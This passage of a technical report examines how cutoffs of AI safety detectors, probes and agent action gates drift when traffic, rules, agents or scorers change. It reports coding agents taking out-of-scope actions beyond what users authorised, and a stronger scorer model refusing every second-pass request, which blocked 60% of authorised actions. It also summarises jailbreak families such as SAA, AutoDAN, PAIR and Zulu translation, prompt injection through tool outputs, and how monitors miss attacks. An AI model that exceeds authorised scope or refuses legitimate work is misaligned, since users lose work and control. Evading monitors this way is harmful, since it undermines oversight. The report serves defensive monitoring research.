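A cutoff set on only 200 prompts is imprecise, and chance alone could produce a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but twelve of the sixteen rates are higher than that. MTK also had fewer false alarms when the researchers set its cutoff on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small sample isn't the main cause. WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, gave similar results, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

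This happened because Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones, so a cutoff set on them was too low for real traffic. MTK and the linear probe also had other Dolly prompts among their harmless reference examples, so they probably gave new Dolly prompts especially low scores. A developer who sets a cutoff on data from the same source as the training examples risks the same mistake.

### What a new cutoff did and didn't fix

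Tehabsim and colleagues then set the cutoffs again on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the other 500. MTK's false-alarm rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the target. Its average detection rate over the twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection rate had come from a cutoff that flagged too many prompts of every kind.

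Detection rates differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. The table gives MTK's detection rates for four families at the new cutoffs. SAA appends an optimised string of text to the request, AutoDAN evolves a template around the request, PAIR has another language model reword it, and the Zulu attacks translate it into Zulu.

| Attacks detected by MTK | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
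|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |

The Zulu row shows that changing the language can have a large effect, and that this effect varies unpredictably between models. The study doesn't include harmless prompts in Zulu, so it can't show whether Zulu speakers would also get more false alarms.

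A high AUROC did not rule out these gaps. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.942, yet it caught only 11.4% of the attacks. If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.94, but a cutoff that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks, because they would all score just below it. The SAA scores on Llama-2 were bunched together in nearly this way. As the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. A small error in a cutoff can therefore make the difference between catching a whole family of attacks and catching almost none of it.

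Results like MTK's were common. Eleven of the sixteen detector-model pairs missed more than 80% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, no internal-state detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

Adding examples of the missed attacks had mixed results. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then reset the cutoff. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A team that patches a scorer after an incident should therefore retest it on the attacks it previously detected.

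These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the tests used published attacks that nobody had tuned to evade them. MTK's released settings were also lucky. They ranked first on three models and second on the fourth by average AUROC, among about 50 random draws of reference prompts and other details.

### How much carries over to actions

None of these four detectors scores an agent's actions, but a gate's developer sets a cutoff in the same way, by scoring a sample of acceptable items and choosing a percentile. So if the sample comes from scripted demonstrations and employees' real tasks score higher, the gate will block more acceptable actions than planned.

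The percentages don't carry over to agent tool calls, which may vary more or less than chatbot prompts. A jailbreak detector looks for hostile text, but an overeager agent can do harm without any, and a gate also has to consider what the user authorised. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) includes a small test of Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier of harmful content, on two datasets. The classifier caught 85% of a curated set of violations with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hostile instructions, it caught 54% with a false-block rate of 10%. The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, while the false-block rate barely moved, so a team that watched only false blocks would not have noticed the change.

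Monitors built for agents have the same weakness. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports that one such monitor had an AUROC of 0.999 in a replay test but poor accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5. The paper also reports that calibrated cutoffs drifted when the researchers applied them to different data.

### Reweighting after a change of base rate

When the base rate changes, a gate with a fixed limit on false blocks can keep its cutoff, but a team that has promised to limit the harmful share of the actions that run needs a new one. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in attacks raised that share from 0.02% to 0.2%, even though the miss rate stayed at 20%.

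Priye and colleagues tested whether old labelled data can restore such a guarantee. Their system sorts users' requests by intent, such as checking a balance or booking a flight, and acts only on predictions that score above a cutoff. The cutoffs were chosen to keep at least 90% of these accepted predictions correct. The paper calls this share precision, whereas a gate's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. The researchers then increased requests that fit none of the known intents to 30% of the total. Only 75.3% of the predictions accepted at the old cutoffs were correct.

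Reweighting makes the old sample resemble the new traffic. If out-of-scope requests were 6.25% of the old sample and are 30% of the new traffic, each out-of-scope request in the old sample gets a weight of 30/6.25, or 4.8, and every other request gets a weight of 70/93.75, or about 0.75. The developer then chooses the cutoff again on the weighted sample. This works when only the base rate changes, because the requests within each group still look the same as before.

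With the exact proportions, reweighting raised the correct share to 93.5%, but the system acted on only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers estimated the proportions instead, it acted on 68.7%, and 86.7% of those predictions were correct, short of the 90% target. For a gate, acting on fewer requests would mean blocking more actions or asking the user more questions. A developer can also estimate a new base rate from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) traces one such method to Lipton and colleagues.

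### When the right answer changes

Reweighting can't correct for a change in which predictions are right if the mix of requests stays the same. In a second experiment, Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same but turned some of the system's confident, correct predictions into errors. Reweighting compares how common each kind of request was before and after the change. Those frequencies were the same, so every weight was 1 and the cutoff didn't move.

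Only new labels helped. When the researchers turned 5% of the confident correct predictions into errors, new labels brought the correct share back to 91.3%, but the system acted on only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the system could no longer certify any cutoff and stopped acting, probably because no cutoff can reliably raise the correct share above 90% when a tenth of the confident answers are wrong regardless of their score.

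A real change of rule is usually less random than that. If a company forbids pushes to one repository, a scorer that knows the new rule can pick out exactly those pushes. The tests with AmPermBench's unstated limits showed that it can't do this without the rule. Xiao proves that any detector must get one of two cases wrong if they look identical to it but a policy it doesn't receive allows one and forbids the other. In 64 such pairs, a check based only on the visible text was right in 64 of 128 cases, and one that also consulted the policy was right in all 128. The policy was a simple list of what to allow and deny, so the perfect score shows only that the missing information was enough to decide these cases.

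Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a list of trusted destinations in Claude Code's settings, which companies can use to supply some of this information. If an administrator removes a repository from the list, the scorer may block a push that it allowed the day before, without retraining or a new cutoff. If the company announces the change only by email, the scorer will keep using the old list.

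A trained classifier is harder to change because its weights contain the old rule. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) changed a safety policy for chatbots to count agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one data set, two classifiers not trained on this rule caught violations of it about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the rules they were trained on.

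The researchers left the classifiers unchanged and trained small probes, on examples labelled under the new policy, to read each classifier's internal state and reverse verdicts that were probably wrong. This closed the gap to within 1.8 points, though some of it remained on a second data set. The share of safe replies flagged on the first data set also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0% for one classifier and from 1.8% to 8.8% for the other. Teaching a scorer a new rule can therefore change its false-block rate, so the old cutoff needs checking even when the scorer applies the new rule well.

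The benign reference set also has to be updated when a new rule makes some of its actions harmful, because leaving them in can raise the cutoff. Suppose a set of 10,000 actions still includes 200 pushes that the new rule forbids, and these get the 200 highest scores once the scorer learns the rule. A cutoff set for a 1% false-block rate on this set will fall midway through those 200 scores, so about half of the forbidden pushes will run.

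## Drift when the agent or the scorer is updated

A gate's error rates can change when a developer updates the agent or replaces the scorer, even if users keep asking for the same work. A linear probe reads the agent's activations, so a new version of the agent directly changes the probe's input. A scorer that reads only text and tool calls should score a given action as it did before, but the new agent may propose different actions. A new scorer may score even the old actions differently.

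### How a shift in scores moves the error rates

Suppose a probe's scores for acceptable actions follow a bell curve, and the developer has set the cutoff so that 1% of them reach it. That cutoff lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. An update to the agent then raises every score by half a standard deviation. The cutoff stays in place, so it is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and 3.4% of acceptable actions reach it. If every score had fallen by half a standard deviation instead, only 0.24% would reach it. For a rise of *d* standard deviations, the new false-block rate is

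1 − Φ(2.33 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*.

The scores of harmful actions move too. The table assumes that they follow a curve of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher.

| Change in every score | False-block rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 25% | 0.98 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 43% | 0.98 |

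AUROC depends only on the ranking, which stays the same in all of these cases, so a team that checked only AUROC after the update would find nothing wrong.

The lower a cutoff's false-block rate, the more a rise in scores multiplies it. The same rise of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5 and a 0.1% rate by nearly five. False blocks also increase if the average stays the same but the scores spread out. If the spread grows by 20%, a cutoff that blocked 1% of acceptable actions blocks 2.6%.

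### Sixteen updates to open models

Shire and Kim measured the effect of real updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They used 16 pairs of publicly released models, each pair consisting of an earlier and a later version of the same size. On the earlier version, they trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and set its cutoff to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through the later version with the probe and cutoff unchanged. They repeated the test for two of the pairs on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests.

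The researchers counted a cutoff as too strict if the update at least doubled the false-alarm rate, and too lenient if it cut that rate by half or more. Ten of the 18 cutoffs became too strict, one became too lenient, and seven stayed between those limits. The table shows five of the tests. A base model only continues text, while an instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions.

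| Update | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, both instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
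| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple of 17 is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) AUROC fell by 0.0058 and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 tests.

Detection improved in all ten tests where the cutoff became too strict, but false positives rose sharply. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a batch of 100,000 would contain 100 harmful prompts. After the Mistral update, the probe would catch 79 of them instead of 40. It would also flag about 15,100 harmless prompts instead of 1,010, or about 360 more false positives for each extra harmful prompt caught.

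The lenient case is more worrying because users rarely complain about a gate that interrupts them less. The detection rate fell by half, and false alarms nearly disappeared. If the scores were normally distributed, lowering every score by one standard deviation would produce roughly the same two changes.

Shire and Kim also tested how well a simple shift in the scores explains the changes in the false-alarm rate. They adjusted the old scores of the harmless prompts to have the new average and spread, then counted how many reached the cutoff. In 63 tests on various layers of the models, this matched the actual change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Adjusting only the average did so in 73%. Adjusting both was somewhat less accurate in the tests that mattered most, matching 17 of the 22 in which the rate had clearly changed.

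With a target false positive rate of 5% instead of 1%, only five of the 18 cutoffs became too strict, as expected from the bell curve. The Mistral base-to-instruct update still raised the rate about fivefold, so the probe would flag roughly a quarter of harmless prompts.

Testing an update only on ordinary prompts can miss a larger change on borderline ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by 17% on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. For a coding agent's gate, the equivalent borderline cases would be deletions and force-pushes that the user has authorised, and a sample of mostly routine commands would contain few of them.

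### What carries over to a deployed agent

The cutoff became too strict in ten of 18 tests, but that rate probably overstates the risk for a company that updates its agent. Eight of the ten cases came from a first group of seven updates, six of which turned a base model into an instruct model. Agents generally run on instruct models already. The researchers chose a second group of nine updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, and eight of those nine started from a model that already followed instructions. One of the eight made the cutoff too strict and one made it too lenient. That combined rate of two in eight is more relevant, although the sample is very small.

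The direction of the change is hard to predict. In the main tests, Shire and Kim averaged the probe's readings over the words of the user's message. The Llama instruct update then made the cutoff too strict, and the Qwen update had little effect. When they read only the last position of the prompt and chose the probe's layer again to suit, both updates made the cutoff too lenient.

Companies also fine-tune models on their own data. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on examples of safe behaviour. After 25 steps of safety training on the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, the false-alarm rate in the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Longer training did not make the problem worse.

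The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe associated with harm. Each result comes from a single training run. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a probe's cutoff will still work after a short update, or after one meant to make the agent safer.

All of these tests used prompts rather than agent actions, on models with at most nine billion parameters. The researchers held the prompts fixed to isolate the change in activations. When a company updates an agent, its behaviour changes as well as its activations, so a probe that scores its actions has to work despite both changes.

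A cutoff can also miss its target without any update, so a team needs to measure before an update to know what the update changed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on an agent that had just read a tool result containing hostile instructions. Each test case consisted of ten attempts by the agent, and flagging any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Two cutoffs intended for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases, although the agent and the probes had not changed.

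### Judging probes by their ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether a probe can still rank harmful items above harmless ones after a model update. The study covered two open models and four kinds of probe, for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts the model should refuse. Duan called a probe stale if its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70.

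Some of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 tests of these updates, and no probe ended below 0.70. Other updates used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the LoRA tests, depending on the variant, and ended below 0.70 in about one in seven.

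The type of probe mattered almost as much as the type of update. Across all updates, 57% of tests on the personal-information probes showed a large fall, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the difference.

The updated models mostly still contained the information the old probes had used, but the probes no longer detected it. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models, learning a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases in one set of tests, though a case only had to regain half the lost AUROC or rise above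 0.70 to count as repaired.

None of the 18 probes in Shire and Kim's main tests was stale by Duan's criteria, even though the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved for 11 of them. Duan concludes that quantisation is the lower-risk kind of update, but the tests show this only for ranking. If quantisation shifted every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at a fixed cutoff would change without any change in AUROC. Duan doesn't report false-alarm rates at a fixed cutoff, so the results don't rule this out.

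The two studies also differ on how much fine-tuning damages ranking. The median fall in AUROC under LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's tests and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. The studies used different models, prompts and training data, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap. A developer who fine-tunes an agent therefore has reason to check both the ranking and the cutoff. Changing the cutoff can't repair the ranking, and the old cutoff may still be wrong after the ranking is repaired.

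### When a new agent acts differently

A scorer that reads only text and tool calls receives the same input when two agents issue the same command after the same conversation, even if their weights differ. Updating the agent can still change the gate's results, because the new agent may propose harmful actions more often or carry out acceptable tasks in a way that scores higher.

Agents differ a great deal in what they propose. When Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to three products, Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's 84 and Qwen Code's 35. Some tasks led to several such actions. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one out-of-scope action, with 32 requests in each row.

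| How the request identified its targets | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named them | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Gave one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| Gave a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| Gave a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

The agents behaved almost identically when the user named the target, but differently when they had to infer it. A team that compared an old and a new agent only on requests that named the target would miss most of the difference.

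Suppose a scorer misses 20% of out-of-scope actions whichever agent proposes them. About five would run if an agent proposed 24 such actions, and about 17 if it proposed 84. Users would suffer more than three times as many unauthorised changes at the same miss rate. The products also differ in their tools and in which actions they send to the scorer, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the model.

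In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) applied one scorer to four models. The scorer rates a written answer from 0 to 10 on qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability, and an answer fails if its overall score is below 7.0. A separate check, which they tested on 400 scenarios, judges tool calls before they run.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
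| Written answers that failed | 17.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe tool calls, no check | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unsafe tool calls, with the check | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

With the same cutoff, the share of failing answers varied threefold between models. Scores averaged 7.45 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the cutoff was only about one standard deviation below the average, and a modest difference in how a model writes could move many answers across it. The 17.0% failure rate for GPT-5.2 isn't fully comparable because the model returned too few usable answers in two of the six subject areas. In the other four, GPT-5.3 failed less than half as often as GPT-5.2. These figures aren't error rates, because the researchers didn't separately establish which answers deserved to fail.

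No published study appears to have measured an action gate's false-block rate and miss rate before and after an update to the agent. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 comes closest, because OpenAI released them about two months apart and the check was the same for both. The percentages for tool calls are all multiples of 0.4%, so they apparently cover 250 of the 400 scenarios, probably the ones annotators had labelled unsafe. If so, the check reduced unsafe calls from 20 to 13 with GPT-5.2 and from 42 to 33 with GPT-5.3. It prevented a similar number each time, but GPT-5.3 made about twice as many unsafe calls without it.

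Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, failures in the written answers fell by almost half, but the number of unsafe tool calls that got past the check rose from 13 to 33. A team that upgraded and looked only at the written answers would have missed that increase. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for coding agents, may simply call tools more readily. They don't report false blocks for each model, so it is unclear whether the check also blocked more acceptable calls from the newer agent.

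A better agent can also trigger more false blocks. Xiao tested the detector that compares an email agent's replies with the emails it has read. At the default cutoff, it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol. When asked to quote or reuse an email, Sol did so fully in 93 of 96 cases and Luna in only 30, and the detector flagged all of these correct replies.

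Sol was also the safer agent. In separate attack tests, instructions planted in an email affected later agents in 19 of 72 cases with Luna and in none with Sol. If the detector had blocked every reply it flagged, Luna's completed tasks would have fallen from 122 to 90 and Sol's from 188 to 93, removing almost all the benefit of the more capable model. These were email replies, not tool calls, but a coding agent's gate could similarly block more of a new agent's actions if that agent more often finishes the deletions its users request.

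Harmful behaviour may also become harder to recognise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models.

### When the scorer changes

A developer may replace the scorer to get better judgement or lower costs, and a provider may update the model behind it. The agent and the scorer can also change together, as they could with the first Codex reviewer, which sometimes ran on the agent's own model. If the old scorer gave a risky command 85 and the new one gives it 75, a gate with a cutoff of 80 stops blocking it, even if the new scorer ranks commands just as well. In the AlignmentCheck tests described earlier, Llama and Claude ranked runs almost equally well but flagged very different shares of the harmless ones.

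Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a new scorer by resending each product's original scoring requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same company, so both models scored the same actions.

| Product | Usual scorer | Misses | Stronger scorer | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 24 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 24 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77 of 84 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 of 84 |
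| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 25 of 35 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 26 of 35 |

The stronger models did no better in Codex and Qwen Code, probably because most of the actions broke rules that the scorer had never received. Claude Code's results improved by accident, because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second, slower pass. Claude Code fails closed, so it treated every refusal as a block. Among 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%).

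The second pass gave no answers, so it cancelled none of the first pass's mistaken blocks. A team that tested the new scorer only on harmful actions would have seen misses fall from 42% to 4% and might well have released it.

The refusals may have come more from the format of the request than from the actions. In another test, based on Qwen Code's scorer, Opus 5.5 also refused in the second pass. Yang and colleagues then added a version with one field renamed, apparently to get an answer. If a field name can cause refusals, a developer can't assume that a prompt written for one model will work with the next.

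Yang and colleagues kept Sonnet 5's approval thresholds, too, when they tested Opus 5.5, so their experiment can't show how well Opus 5.5 would do with a suitable prompt and its own thresholds. They report that the version of Claude Code's scorer they tested sets such thresholds, although Anthropic's March description of the scorer mentions only a yes-or-no answer.

Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same set of actions, using the same instructions and procedure, and the miss rate ranged from 29% to 87%. Adding tool outputs and details of each target, such as its owner, cut Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. A developer who has worked out what context to give one scorer may therefore need to repeat that work for its replacement.

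### Verdicts that vary from run to run

A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, which makes it hard to tell whether an update has changed anything. In three runs by Yang and colleagues, for example, Claude Code's usual scorer missed between 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions, although nobody had updated it between runs.

If the scorer's verdict on each of the 24 actions were an independent coin toss, the number of misses would have a standard deviation of √(24 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so two runs of an unchanged scorer could easily differ by six misses. Only a change of seven or more would be good evidence of drift. With 240 actions, a change of about nine percentage points in the miss rate would be enough. Real scorers should vary less than this because some actions are clear-cut,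 but the three runs varied at least as much as the calculation predicts.

By that standard, the small increases in misses with the stronger Codex and Qwen Code scorers could be due to chance, but the jump from 23 to 134 false blocks is far too large for chance to explain. A developer can measure the noise in advance by running the old scorer on the same actions several times. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise but doesn't make up for having only 24 harmful actions to test.

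## Finding drift and resetting the cutoff

An operator that has kept its benign reference set can check for score drift after an update without labelling anything new. Suppose the set holds 10,000 acceptable actions and 100 of them reached the cutoff under the old version. If 230 reach it when the operator rescores the same actions with the new version, the false-block rate has risen from 1% to about 2.3%. The operator needs the actions themselves, with their full context, because it can't rescore them from the old scores alone.

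This check works when the scorer changes, or when a probe reads the activations of a new agent. It fails when the agent changes but the scorer reads only text, because the stored actions get the same scores as before. In that case the operator has to run the new agent on saved tasks and have people label the actions it proposes.

### Estimating the new false-block rate

Counting depends on the few actions near the top of the scale. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim also tried an estimate that uses every stored item. It needs the cutoff *T*, the average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the benign scores before the update, and the same two numbers, μ₁ and σ₁, after it. Treating the scores as a bell curve, the false-alarm rate changes by a factor of about

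[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Suppose the old scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the cutoff is 43.3, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. About 1% of benign items reach it. If the update moves the average to 23 and the standard deviation to 11, the cutoff is only 1.85 standard deviations above the average. About 3.3% of benign items now reach it, so the factor is 3.3. Shire and Kim raised a flag whenever the factor was at least 2 or at most 0.5.

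They compared this estimate with other checks in 156 cases, each covering one layer of a model in one update. A case counted as damaged if the false-alarm rate on a separate set of prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 2% | 0% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 10% |
| Count of stored prompts over the cutoff | 94% | 11% |
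| General test for a changed distribution | 97% | 46% |

The AUROC check used Duan's criteria for a stale probe. The general Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new scores, so it also reacts to changes that hardly affect the cutoff. Comparing the two models' internal representations was no more useful. In the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity never fell below 0.993 (1 means identical), yet false alarms more than tripled.

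Counting is also error-prone, because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% cutoff. The bell-curve estimate is less sensitive to those ten prompts, but it depends on the scores fitting the curve. When Shire and Kim artificially moved every score by a fixed amount, the estimate flagged 95% of the damaging shifts and 43% of those that were not damaging. A team with tens of thousands of stored actions can count instead. Counting is also the only option if the scorer returns just a verdict or a few levels.

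### What a reset restores

If the rate has moved, the operator can use the scores just computed to choose a new cutoff the same way as the original. In nine tests, resetting the cutoff on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 98% and 102% of its target. The table shows what happened to detection after the Mistral base-to-instruct update.

| | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts detected |
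|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 40% |
| After it, old cutoff | 15.1% | 79% |
| After it, reset cutoff | About 1% | 35% |

The reset removed all of the extra detection and left the probe slightly worse than before the update. With the other updates, detection after a reset stayed near its old level or rose. None of the nine cutoffs had become too lenient, so these tests don't show how much lost detection a reset can recover.

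A reset uses only acceptable items, so the operator has to check detection separately on labelled harmful cases. These can be stored cases, but they should cover each kind of harm. Shire and Kim deliberately trained some updates to weaken detection of a single category. In three of these updates, neither AUROC nor the estimated rate showed any sign of the loss. Testing on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed it in all three, although the researchers designed that check after seeing the results of the attack.

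The team also has to restrict who can edit the reference set, since anyone who can add items to it can influence the cutoff.

Resetting the cutoff using recent, unreviewed traffic instead of a reviewed set is risky because the gate becomes more lenient when attacks become more common. An operator might find that the old cutoff flagged the top 2% of traffic and set the new one to flag the top 2% as well. This worked in Shire and Kim's tests while the harmful share of traffic stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts filled the top of the ranking and pushed the cutoff up, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

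Duan's repair, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, doesn't remove the need to reset the cutoff either. Shire and Kim tried it with two kinds of mapping. The false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one mapping and in 13 of 27 with the other.

### Berlin's fixed scale

A reset changes the required cutoff, which is awkward if many customers have chosen their own. In July 2026, Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposed solving this by releasing each version of a detector with a conversion from its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which each value stands for a false-alarm rate.

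| Converted score | Benign items at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.3% corresponds to about 0.40. Berlin refits the conversion on benign scores from each new model, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that setting. Another team can use the same score to send an alert at 0.30. A converted score of 0.50 doesn't mean an item has a 50% chance of being harmful.

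The card-fraud test shows how uneven raw scores can be. The raw cutoffs for false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% were 0.0036 and 0.0207, while the cutoff for 0.01% was 0.9993. Of the 139,315 genuine payments that Berlin hadn't used for fitting, 13 reached the 0.01% cutoff, a rate of 0.0093%. Because there were so few, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.005% to 0.016%. Below 0.01%, the conversion is mostly extrapolation.

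Berlin fitted and tested a single model, so the experiment shows that the scale is accurate for one release but doesn't test whether it stays accurate over several. It should if the developer refits it for each release and ordinary traffic stays the same. If the traffic changes between releases, a score of 0.50 no longer corresponds to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The scale covers only false alarms, so Berlin compares candidate models separately, by how much they detect at the same false-alarm rate.

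### Blocked actions have no outcome

Traffic can change at any time, so a team also has to monitor the gate between updates. The team can learn what happened after an allowed action, but not what a blocked action would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

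Retraining a scorer on outcomes can then preserve its mistakes. Suppose a scorer wrongly blocks every push to a company's second repository. The record of completed actions contains no such pushes, so the retrained scorer has no evidence that they are harmless. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) expresses the bias as

share of the training data ∝ share of proposals × chance of being run

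If a gate allows 1% of one kind of action and all of another, a developer can correct for the imbalance by counting each allowed example of the first kind 100 times. This correction is impossible for actions above a fixed cutoff, because none of them run. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this case and calls using only the accepted items "naive". A gate could let a few randomly chosen blocked actions run to collect outcomes, but that is reasonable only for actions that are easy to undo.

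If we don't know which blocked actions were harmful, we can only give the error rates as ranges. Suppose a gate blocks 50 of 10,000 actions, and a full review of the rest finds two harmful ones. The miss rate is between 4% (2/52), if all 50 blocks were correct, and 100%, if all 50 were mistakes. The false-block rate is between 0% and 0.5% in the same two cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such ranges make it harder to assess whether a system has the "appropriate levels of accuracy" that the EU AI Act requires.

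An agent's blocked commands are easier to check than a judge's decisions, because a reviewer can read the command and ask the user whether it was authorised. Running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace can also show much of what it would have done. Users' overrides are weaker evidence, because people ask for a retry only when they care about the result.

### How long drift takes to show

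A team can miss small changes for a long time even when it labels some of the traffic. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of requests and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints. When they turned 2.5% of the system's confident, correct predictions into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 monitored requests only 11.3% of the time, which matches 17 of 150 simulated runs.

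Drift takes time to detect because errors are few. If a gate's false-block rate doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, the expected number of false blocks in 1,000 acceptable actions rises from four to eight, and chance alone easily moves the count by two or more. With 5,000 actions, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, which is a clear increase. A change in the miss rate takes much longer to measure. Reviewers would need about 100 harmful actions to recognise a rise from 10% to 20%, which means labelling about 100,000 actions if 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

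A monitor can avoid most of this labelling if it has some other sign of error. Sandoval and Topcu used their probes, which estimate from a safety classifier's internal state how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Their monitor counts suspicious verdicts with a method called CUSUM, which in its standard form keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + 1 if the verdict is suspicious − allowance)

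The allowance is slightly more than the usual share of suspicious verdicts, so the total stays near zero in normal traffic and climbs if the share stays above the allowance. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level.

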